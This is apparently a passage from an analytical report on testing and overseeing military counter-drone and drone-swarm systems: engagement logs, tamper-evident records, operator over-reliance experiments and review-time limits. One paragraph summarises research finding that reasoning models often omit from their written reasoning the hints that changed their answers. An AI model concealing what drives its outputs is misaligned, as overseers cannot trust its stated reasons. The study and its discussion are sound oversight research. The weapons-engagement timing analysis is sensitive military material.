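Officials can field many counter-drone systems while still testing them. After the first month of trials, the airfield could use its gun in approval mode and only over the water, while testers kept working towards permission for wider use. This gives the airfield some protection early and limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do. The arrangement works only if somebody keeps collecting the results and has the authority to withdraw the gun.

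The auditors identified a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but did not confirm that this had happened. Outsiders are now less likely to spot such a case because, by July 31, 2026, the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had demanded an explanation. POGO, a watchdog group, has put copies of the old reports online, but these do not include results from new tests.

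## Keeping records that let a decision be checked

Trials can show how often a weapon fails, but an investigator who wants to know why it fired at a particular object needs its records. When the frigate Hessen fired at an American drone in 2024, the public never learned whether the ship's allies had said the drone was not theirs or had not replied. A line or two from its communications log would probably show which happened.

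### What an investigator needs

To check a decision, an investigator needs the sensor readings, the history of each track, the classification scores and the software version. The scores matter because a screen may show the same label, "hostile", for an object that scored 0.61 and one that scored 0.99. The track history can show that two tracks swapped labels when their paths crossed. The version number has to identify everything that affects the result, including alarm thresholds and the weights of any neural network (the numbers learned in training), because an update may have replaced them before the investigation.

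The log should also include the orders in force. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), defines an unintended engagement by what commanders and operators meant to target, so investigators need a record of the intended targets.

Records can easily omit what the operator saw. In the drone-control app that Krishnan and Ting built in 2014, a crashed drone stayed on the map indefinitely at its last reported position. An operator who relied on that map would look careless to an investigator who had only the drones' true positions.

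The log also has to show exactly what the operator did. In Krishnan and Ting's new design, takeoffs and orders that send several drones somewhere always need a tap, but some simple commands may be confirmed automatically after a short grace period. An entry that reads only "confirmed" would therefore not show whether the operator had tapped the screen.

### A mistaken engagement, entry by entry

Suppose the gun at the seaside airfield shoots down a coastguard drone on its way back from a search. The log is fictional.

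| Time | Entry | Question it answers | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00:00.0 | Approval mode, fire over water only, software 4.2 | What could the gun do by itself? | Whether the crew broke their orders |
| 18:41:10.0 | Radar starts track 17 at 3,000 metres, closing at 30 metres a second | When could the crew first have acted? | How much time they had |
| 18:41:25.0 | Classifier scores: drone 0.98, hostile 0.61 | How close was the decision? | Whether a small change would have altered the label |
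| 18:41:40.0 | No match on the list of friendly flights, last updated at 16:05 | Did the system check for friendly drones? | Whether the check or the list was at fault |
| 18:41:52.0 | Screen shows track 17 in red as "hostile", with no score | What did the operator know? | Whether she ignored the doubt or never saw it |
| 18:42:03.1 | Server receives a coastguard request to hold fire | Did a warning arrive? | Whether the coastguard tried to stop the shot |
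| 18:42:03.9 | Operator presses "approve" | Who authorised the shot, and when? | Whether a person or a fault fired the gun |
| 18:42:04.6 | Gun fires at 1,362 metres | Where was the target? | Whether the shot was within the permitted area |
| 18:42:05.5 | Coastguard request appears on the screen | Could she have known? | Whether she disregarded the request |

The last entry shows that the request appeared on the operator's screen 1.6 seconds after she approved the shot. Without that entry, she would seem to be at fault, because the request reached the server 0.8 seconds before her approval. The more useful finding is that the list was over two and a half hours old and nothing on the screen showed its age. The airfield's log can't show that the coastguard filed the flight at 17:30, but the coastguard's own records might.

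This log also has gaps. It contains no picture, so nobody can tell whether the coastguard's markings were visible. And if the clocks on the server and the operator's console were a second apart, the request may really have arrived after she approved the shot.

### Clocks that disagree

The airfield has a few clocks, but a swarm of 50 drones has at least 50. A cheap quartz clock might drift by 20 parts in a million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. Drones normally correct this drift with satellite time signals, which an adversary can jam or spoof.

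Two drones can measure the difference between their clocks by exchanging messages. Suppose drone A sends a message when its clock reads 100.000 seconds. Drone B receives it at 100.720 by its own clock and replies at 100.730, and A gets the reply at 100.050. If the message takes as long in each direction, B's clock is ahead by

((100.720 − 100.000) + (100.730 − 100.050)) / 2 = 0.700 seconds.

The messages spent a total of 0.040 seconds in transit, so the estimate is off by at most 0.020 seconds, even if one direction took longer than the other. The drones can log the offset without adjusting their clocks, and an investigator can correct the times later. The exchanges use some bandwidth and stop when the link is lost.

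When clocks are unreliable, counters can still put some events in order. Each machine numbers its events and sends its latest number with every message, and the receiver raises its own counter above that number. A cause then always has a lower number than its effect. But counters can't order unconnected events. At the airfield, the server and the console exchanged no messages between the coastguard's request and the approval, so counters wouldn't show which came first.

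### Records that go down with the drone

If a drone is destroyed, its log is lost. Sending everything to the operator would preserve the record but needs too much bandwidth. Krishnan and Ting estimate that high-definition video from a moving drone takes roughly 8 to 12 megabits a second. At 10 megabits a second each, 50 drones would need 500 megabits a second. Krishnan and Ting propose analysing the video on board and sending back a box marking the object, along with a low-quality preview.

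Drones can send their log entries and keep their video on board. If each drone in a swarm of 50 writes ten 200-byte entries a second, the swarm produces 0.8 megabits of log data a second. A drone might also send one still picture at the moment of a decision. A half-megabyte picture takes four seconds to send at one megabit a second, which is slow, but it may be the only way to find out later what the target looked like.

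Drones can also keep copies of each other's logs. If each drone has a one in three chance of being destroyed, independently of the rest, a log with copies on two neighbours is lost only one time in 27. The two copies add 1.6 megabits a second of traffic across the swarm. But neighbours are often destroyed together, so one copy should go to a distant drone or to the operator, which takes more relays. The last second or so of data before a drone is hit may never get copied.

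### A decision that no single log contains

Even if every log survives, investigators still have to combine them. In the auction where drones B and C both flew to the Centre area, each drone's log would record that drone as the winner. An investigator with only C's log would conclude that the auction had worked. With both logs, she could see that B sent a bid of 80 and that C never recorded receiving it.

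Drones therefore need to log what they sent and received as well as what they decided. Numbering messages helps, because a jump from message 6 to 8 shows that message 7 is missing even if the sender's log is gone. Krishnan and Ting's 2014 system used sequence numbers to detect lost messages. If the choice of target is moving into the software that commands the drones, as CSIS argues, that software needs its own log.

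### Detecting changes and replaying the decision

After a bad engagement, someone may want to alter the log. A checksum, a number computed from a message to catch transmission errors, can't prevent this, because whoever changes an entry can compute a new checksum. Krishnan and Ting's 2014 messages didn't even have checksums, so a corrupted command could pass for a valid one.

Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, forming a chain, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The drone also signs the log with a secret key. A typical fingerprint takes 32 bytes and a signature 64, so including both in every 200-byte entry would make the log almost 50% larger. Signing only every hundredth entry adds far less data, but leaves the newest entries unsigned for up to ten seconds.

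Someone who has the key can still rebuild the whole chain or remove its latest entries. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to another organisation makes both detectable. Even a properly signed entry can be false. For example, if spoofing gave a drone a false position, its log will contain that position.

Investigators can also replay the decision by feeding the recorded inputs into the same software, changing one thing at a time. If the airfield's software labels track 17 "friendly" when given an up-to-date list, the old list caused the original label. Replay requires every version of the software, any random numbers it used and the order in which messages arrived. A maker that updates its software weekly has to keep 52 versions a year, along with hardware that can run them. If the replay doesn't reproduce the original decision, either something is missing from the log or the software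 doesn't always produce the same result from the same inputs.

### What official texts require

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's technology and data to be "auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but it does not list what a log must contain. "Relevant personnel" could mean the programme's own engineers, so a weapon might meet the requirement even if an independent investigator had nothing to check.

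The directive also adopts the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. These would help an investigator learn how engineers trained the airfield's classifier, but not what the operator's screen showed at 18:42. The directive also makes the Pentagon's testing office responsible for standards on collecting data after systems are fielded, which comes closer to covering such records, though the office now has about half its former staff. A further requirement is protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference or an unintended engagement could cause, but it doesn't mention logs.

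The principles for the responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in 2021 include "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". What this requires depends largely on who decides what is appropriate, as with the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" of judgement.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4, is more specific. It would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions "sufficient to enable post-engagement review". The requirement applies only as far as practicable, and the bill doesn't mention the operator's screen, the evidence that cleared her at the airfield. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill included substantial parts of Kelly's proposal.

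Kelly's bill would also set up a central store of incident reports, modelled on the systems airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. It would include cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target, even if nobody fired. These cases should be more common than accidents. If operators catch 19 of every 20 wrong selections, a store that holds only accidents would miss 95% of them. Operators could report concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal, which matters because many near misses come to light only if the person involved reports them.

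### A record is not an explanation

Engineers can save a neural network's inputs, its weights and the score of 0.61 and still have no human-readable reason for its decision. An investigator could use Krishnan and Ting's layers to find that the software had picked the wrong car, but not why it had done so.

Explanation software is meant to fill this gap, but its explanations may not match what the network computes. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same map, so those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test because their maps changed.

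Language models can write out their reasons, but those are not always faithful either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. But later that year, the evaluation group METR found that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it.

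The experiments did not involve weapons, and newer models have since replaced those tested. But the results suggest that a model's written reason deserves more confidence when the model had to work through a long plan than when it made a quick judgement, such as whether an object looked hostile.

Investigators can test any explanation by replaying the engagement with changed inputs. Suppose the airfield's software lists the object's straight flight towards the runway as the reason for the "hostile" label. If the investigators replay the engagement with a curved path and the score stays at 0.61, that explanation is probably wrong. If the score falls to 0.2, the explanation has some support, provided the altered flight is realistic enough.

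### If an enemy captures the log

One objection to keeping detailed logs is that the enemy could recover them from drones that crash in its territory. A captured log could reveal where the other drones were, the range at which their sensors detected objects, and which decoys the system scored as real targets. Storing copies on neighbouring drones increases the risk, because one wreck might then hold the records of three drones.

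Encryption can largely protect a drone's logs if an enemy captures it. The drone can carry a key that only encrypts entries, while the key that decrypts them stays at base. An enemy who recovers the drone then cannot read the log, except for any recent entries still unencrypted in working memory. The drone cannot read its old entries either, so it must store the data it needs for the flight separately. If the base loses its key, investigators cannot read the logs.

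Leaving classification scores out of the log would protect less than it appears to, because an enemy who recovers a working classifier can show it decoys and read off the scores. The positions of other drones are a better reason for caution, and drones could delete them once the operator confirms receiving a copy. Jamming may block that confirmation, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether a drone about to be lost should keep or erase its records.

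Kelly's bill would apply the usual classification rules to the incident store and require a classified briefing for the defence committees at least twice a year. The public might therefore learn as little as it has about the lasers near the Texas border. Publishing the log's fingerprint soon after an engagement would partly address this. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if officials release the log years later, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the log hasn't been changed since.

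## Measuring how far operators rely on the machine

The airfield's log can show that an operator approved one shot after reading one label. To find out whether she relies on the labels too much or too little, testers need many of her decisions, including some where the label was wrong.

### One hundred recommendations

Suppose the airfield's system labels 100 objects as hostile or harmless. The operator either accepts each label or replaces it with the other one.

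| Machine's label | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| All | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Over 100 decisions, the operator agrees with the machine 95 times. She accepts seven wrong labels and rejects two right ones, so together they make nine errors. The machine alone would make ten, so her supervision removes one error, although the high agreement rate looks like good teamwork.

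Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, which she does in seven cases out of ten, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one, which she does in two cases out of 90, or about 2%. Neither rate can be worked out from the agreement figure alone. An operator who accepted all 90 right labels and five wrong ones would also agree with the machine 95% of the time, but would make only five errors. Another who accepted 85 right labels and all ten wrong ones would agree just as often but make 15 errors, five more than the machine alone.

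An operator improves on the machine only if more than half of her rejections are justified, since each justified rejection removes an error and each unjustified one adds an error. That is hard when the machine is right 90% of the time, because she has to pick out objects it usually gets wrong. She can do so only if she knows something the machine doesn't, for example from looking out of the window or calling the coastguard.

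The errors also have different consequences. If the operator accepts a wrong "hostile" label, the gun may shoot down a friendly aircraft, and if she accepts a wrong "harmless" label, an attacker may get through. Testers should count these cases separately.

### What she would have decided alone

The table may exaggerate the machine's influence, because the operator might have made some of the same mistakes without it. To check, testers can ask for her own label before they show her the machine's. Suppose they get these results:

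| Machine's label | Her first label | Her final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | Accepts | 70 |
| Right | Different | Accepts | 18 |
| Right | Different | Rejects | 2 |
| Wrong | Same | Accepts | 2 |
| Wrong | Different | Accepts | 5 |
| Wrong | Different | Rejects | 3 |

On her own she would have made 22 errors, so she gains a lot from the machine. The machine was right in 20 of those cases, and she switched to its answer in 18 of them, or 90%. But in the eight cases where she was right and the machine was wrong, she kept her own answer only three times, or 38%, and switched to the wrong answer five times. She also accepted two other wrong labels, but she had already made those mistakes herself.

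*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) studies people using software that detects intrusions into drone systems. To measure reliance, the researchers record participants' decisions before and after they see the software's output. They treat a fall in the share of initially correct answers that participants keep as a possible sign of over-reliance. They also give participants a trust questionnaire, but keep its results separate from the decisions.

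Both tables leave out objects that the machine gave no warning about. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. To measure omissions at the airfield, testers could set the system to miss a drone, fly it in, and see whether the crew notice it. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to take it.

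A trust questionnaire can't replace these measurements. An operator might rate the system six out of seven because she correctly believes that it is right about 90% of the time, but she still wouldn't know which of its labels are wrong.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In a task much like the airfield operator's, participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

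Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

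Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

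A change of answer can correct a mistake or create one, so this curve doesn't measure over-reliance by itself. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. More knowledge of AI seems to have helped them choose when to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

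| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the advice was wrong, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

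The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, but the two groups had nearly the same average trust score, so an army that used only the questionnaire would have missed the difference. In the researchers' statistical model, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

Skill may help explain the gap between civilians and cadets, since the civilians did barely better than chance in practice and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets learn about AI as part of their education, which may have helped. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove training made the difference.

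Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but their counts make this doubtful. The advice was correct about half the time, so the cadets should have received correct advice in roughly 258 of their 516 easier AI rounds. The researchers counted 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the 229 include many rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. The researchers say their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

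### Experiments that found distrust or no effect

Soldiers may treat advice differently when they have to decide whether to kill someone. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

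*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but objects that legal scholars often assume, without evidence, that soldiers will rubber-stamp a machine's advice.

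He is right to ask for evidence, but comparing a machine with a human adviser does not show whether people rely on either appropriately. Suppose participants approved 80% of unjustified strikes when an officer recommended them and 70% when a machine did. They would show aversion to the machine and still approve most of its bad recommendations. To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases with a known right answer, which are easier to construct for identifying aircraft silhouettes than for judging acceptable civilian harm.

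*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, some of them right and some wrong. The experiment found that the labels had no effect in either direction.

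Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates for the sharper video imply that trainees chose correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when he had a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of the mistakes with the camera, so the lack of an effect wasn't simply because the task was too easy.

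The researchers had told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and its result may not apply to radar tracks of objects the operator cannot see. Dobos and colleagues conclude only that soldiers don't always give weight to a machine's input, although both supporters and critics of military AI tend to assume they do.

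### Supervising a swarm

Supervising a swarm is harder than checking one label at a time, because the operator often can't tell how well the swarm is performing. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, participants supervised robots that searched for targets under manual, shared or fully autonomous control. Participants tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics, because its performance was hard to see.

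*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, an online study, varied how far members of a swarm degraded and found that participants were less willing to rely on a swarm with more degraded members, even when the researchers controlled for how many targets it acquired. Their reluctance could be sensible if the failures were likely to continue. But the 50-drone search of the valley has to cope with losing up to ten drones, and an operator who sees six crash might take over from a swarm that is still within its limits. A display of the area searched would give her a better basis for deciding whether to take over.

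In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass tested their theory that operators trust a more reliable swarm more and therefore rely on it more. Earlier experiments had produced contradictory results. In their study, 32 people supervised a swarm of drones in a foraging task, and the results supported the theory at least in part.

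If reliability has its effect through trust in this way, a questionnaire can help predict how often an operator will accept a swarm's advice, though she won't necessarily accept the right advice. In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, the same researchers varied how reliable the swarm was and how much of its reasoning operators could see, again with 32 participants. Higher trust was associated with more reliance and faster responses, whatever the trust was based on. But trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections of bad advice, while trust based on transparency was associated with more.

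This is a strong reason not to judge operators by their trust scores. Two operators could give the same high score, one because the swarm has rarely failed and the other because she can follow what it is doing. The results suggest that the second is more likely to catch a mistake. However, these are correlations in a small laboratory sample, so adding information to a real control screen may not have the same effect.

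More recent swarm experiments have not established how reliance develops over time. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people directed a simulated 25-member swarm through a robot helper in a space without obstacles. The results were consistent with earlier findings that more autonomy can reduce an operator's workload. But the tasks were short, and the researchers left longer-term adaptation, changes in trust and recovery from failures to future work.

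### What military personnel say

Surveys record what soldiers and officers say about machines, which may differ from how they use them. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, describes a 2019 survey of trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The Canberra Times article *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* reports that 800 trainees took part. Most were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" to deploy in a combat team with the robots most able to think and act for themselves.

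Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka return to survey data from the academy's cadets in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (2025). They note that evidence on how algorithmic combat affects military personnel is still limited. The cadets in 2019 were reacting to imagined robots, years before today's AI systems, and some may well have changed their minds since.

Senior American officers were less hostile. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine features, such as how precise the technology was, how many civilians it killed and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

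| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Control shared with a person | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

On average, the officers leaned slightly towards trusting fully autonomous technology, scoring just above the neutral point of 0.5, although Lushenko stresses their scepticism. Going from full autonomy to shared control raised trust by 0.09, or about a third of a point on the original scale. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated technologies used by troops in battle, so their answers may be more relevant to drones than to decisions about going to war.

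Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The survey didn't ask respondents to use a technology, so it measured their attitudes instead. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (November 2023), Lushenko warned that officers can support using AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. A low trust score is therefore weak evidence that an officer would refuse to field a system.

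One overall score can also hide opposing opinions. In the 2025 West Point survey, the cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but they were also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. The cadets' doubts fit with their better resistance to wrong advice, although the experiment does not show that the doubts caused it.

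According to Kahn and colleagues, Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found a similar mixture in an earlier survey, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Those cadets trusted AI in principle but had conservative opinions about how to use and oversee it.

### Showing how confident the machine is

Telling people how well a machine has been tested can change how much they rely on it, though not always by much. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers when told the AI had been extensively tested. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI more than average. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the difference was small among comparable civilians.

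Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their reliance to a system's proven quality, but both kinds of adviser in the experiment were right about half the time, however they were described. The cadets were responding to what the researchers had told them. In an army, this habit would be useful if test reports were honest and harmful if a manufacturer exaggerated them.

A confidence score for each object could help more than a general description, because it shows the operator where to look. Suppose the airfield's system is highly confident about 80 of its 100 labels, two of which are wrong, and less confident about the other 20, eight of which are wrong. The operator accepts the 80 and checks the 20 with a camera. If she gets 16 of those right, the team makes six errors instead of nine.

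Without the camera, the scores would help her much less. Of the 20 doubtful labels, 12 are right, so rejecting all of them would raise the total to 14 errors. The scores must also reflect how likely each label is to be right. If spoofing or a new type of decoy causes the software to give wrong labels high confidence scores, they will direct her attention away from the objects she most needs to check.

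### When explanations help and when they mislead

In the Israeli experiments, participants' willingness to approve a strike differed depending on whether the information came from a human officer or the machine, but the difference disappeared when they were given more detail. According to the abstract, explanations also led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That is encouraging, but closing the gap between the two sources does not prove that participants made better decisions, because they could become equally willing to accept good and bad recommendations.

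At the airfield, a persuasive explanation might lead the operator to accept all 90 correct labels instead of 88, and all ten wrong ones instead of seven. Her agreement with the machine would rise from 95% to 100%, and she would probably report more trust. But the team would make ten errors instead of nine, as many as the machine would make without her.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or take too much mental effort, especially for people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage users to question the advice and check it independently. A camera picture beside the label may therefore be more useful to the airfield operator than a sentence about why the software chose "hostile", which might not match what the software computed.

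### Deciding before seeing the advice

All participants in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before they saw any advice. At West Point, the cadets also saw their first answer again when they were given the chance to change it. Answering first probably encouraged people to think for themselves, but it may also have made them stubborn when the advice was right. Since nobody saw the advice first, the experiments cannot show how large either effect was.

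The procedure also takes time. Spending ten seconds on an independent judgement seems acceptable when the crew have 100 seconds, as they did with the object approaching the airfield from three kilometres away. If the same object first appeared at 600 metres, they would have only 20 seconds, and the judgement would use half of them. A crew could still practise deciding first in training, where the delay does no harm and the testers learn how good each operator is without the machine.

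### Seeing the machine fail, and being busy

People who have only seen a machine succeed tend to stop checking it. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making software more accurate can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

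Failures can also make people rely on a machine too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. Dobos and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err.

Suppose the airfield operator watches several failures in training and becomes more suspicious. She now rejects six of the ten wrong labels instead of three, but also eight of the 90 right ones instead of two. Her over-reliance has fallen from 70% to 40%, yet the team makes 12 errors, compared with nine before and ten for the machine alone. If she learns instead that gulls at dusk cause most of the machine's errors, she may be able to reject the same six wrong labels and only two right ones, which would reduce the team's errors to six. Training should therefore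 include the conditions in which the machine is likely to fail, as well as examples of its failures.

An operator's workload also affects how much she should rely on the machine. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which people followed a decision tree to classify objects as hostile or non-hostile. At each of four workload levels, the researchers measured how often people caught hostile objects and how often they raised false alarms. They used those rates to design policies for deciding which cases the machine should refer to a person, then compared the policies in a second experiment.

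Suppose an operator at an airfield, without the machine's help, is right 95% of the time with six objects on her screen but only 80% of the time with 15. The machine is right 90% of the time in both cases. When she disagrees with the machine, she has good reason to trust her own judgement if there are six objects, but if there are 15 she should usually accept its label unless she has strong evidence against it. A crew that passes a test with few objects on the screen may therefore still overrule the machine too often during a large attack.

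### How far students stand in for crews

None of these experiments put a crew under fire. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned a little course credit for finishing it, whether or not their answers were right. A counter-drone crew may use the same system for months and see it succeed hundreds of times before it makes a serious mistake. That would give the effect Lyell and Coiera describe time to build up, which a 12-minute survey hardly does.

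The aircraft experiments also used advice that was wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. Participants who noticed this had good reason to ignore the advice, so the experiments may well underestimate how much people would over-rely on a machine that is right 95% of the time.

Danger could make operators rely on the machine more or less. Operators with only a few seconds may accept a label because they can't check it. But the Israeli results suggest that people may become more cautious about a machine's advice as the possible harm to others grows. Those participants were military personnel using a realistic replica, so they are better stand-ins than civilians for officers who approve strikes, but a weaker guide to what a gun crew will do when a drone is flying at them. Lushenko also acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce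 the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis.

Laboratory results are more useful for finding problems than for predicting rates. An experiment showing that a control screen's explanations made people accept more wrong labels would be a reasonable basis for changing the screen. But it would be a mistake to assume that a gun crew will follow wrong advice 8% of the time just because cadets did so in a survey. Crews differ from cadets in skill, workload and experience of the machine, and any of these could change the rate.

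An army can estimate the over-reliance rate more accurately by testing its own crews in a simulator with the actual control screen, on shifts long enough for them to get bored. Even then, the test needs many wrong recommendations. If an operator accepts seven out of ten wrong recommendations, her true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 96 wrong recommendations. A machine that errs once in 100 decisions would take about 9,600 decisions to produce that many.

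Testers can insert errors to save time, but if they insert too many, the crew will notice and stop trusting the machine. It is better to spread the errors over many crews. Thirty-two crews who each face three wrong recommendations among 100 would supply the 96, and the machine would still look 97% accurate to each crew. Decisions by the same crew are not fully independent, so the estimate would be somewhat less precise than calculated. Testers should also report the results for each crew, because an average over-reliance rate of 30% could mean that every crew misses some errors or that a few crews miss nearly all of theirs.

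## Whether operators can overrule the machine in time

A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 2 kilometres in 40 seconds. If radar detects it at that distance, the software takes 10 seconds to track and classify it, and an interceptor takes 8 seconds to reach it, the operator has 22 seconds to decide.

That is probably enough for one drone. But if eight arrive together and she needs six seconds for each, she can review only three, because she would finish the fourth 34 seconds after detection, two seconds too late to launch an interceptor. In approval mode the system leaves the other five alone, and in veto mode it engages all five, including any that are friendly.

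If one of the eight is friendly and she reviews them in random order, there is a five-in-eight chance that she never gets to it.

In veto mode, she has the full 22 seconds to object only if the software waits until the last moment to launch. An earlier launch may leave time for a second shot if the first misses, but it gives her less time.

The time the operator has depends heavily on drone speed and detection range. A drone flying at 100 metres a second would leave her two seconds, too little for even one review. If the radar detected the slower drones at 3.3 kilometres instead of 2, she would have 48 seconds, enough to review all eight. The fastest Russian drones can leave Ukraine's mobile gun crews about six seconds to react, enough for one review in this example.

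### How many drones one person can supervise

A swarm commander often has more time than a counter-drone operator but must watch many more machines. The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that sent air and ground robots through mock towns at military training sites. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes one team's system, designed for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a rival team used the final exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150.

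In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes. They studied the first team's two commanders at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Software estimated a commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

| Period | Overloaded estimates | Share |
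|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
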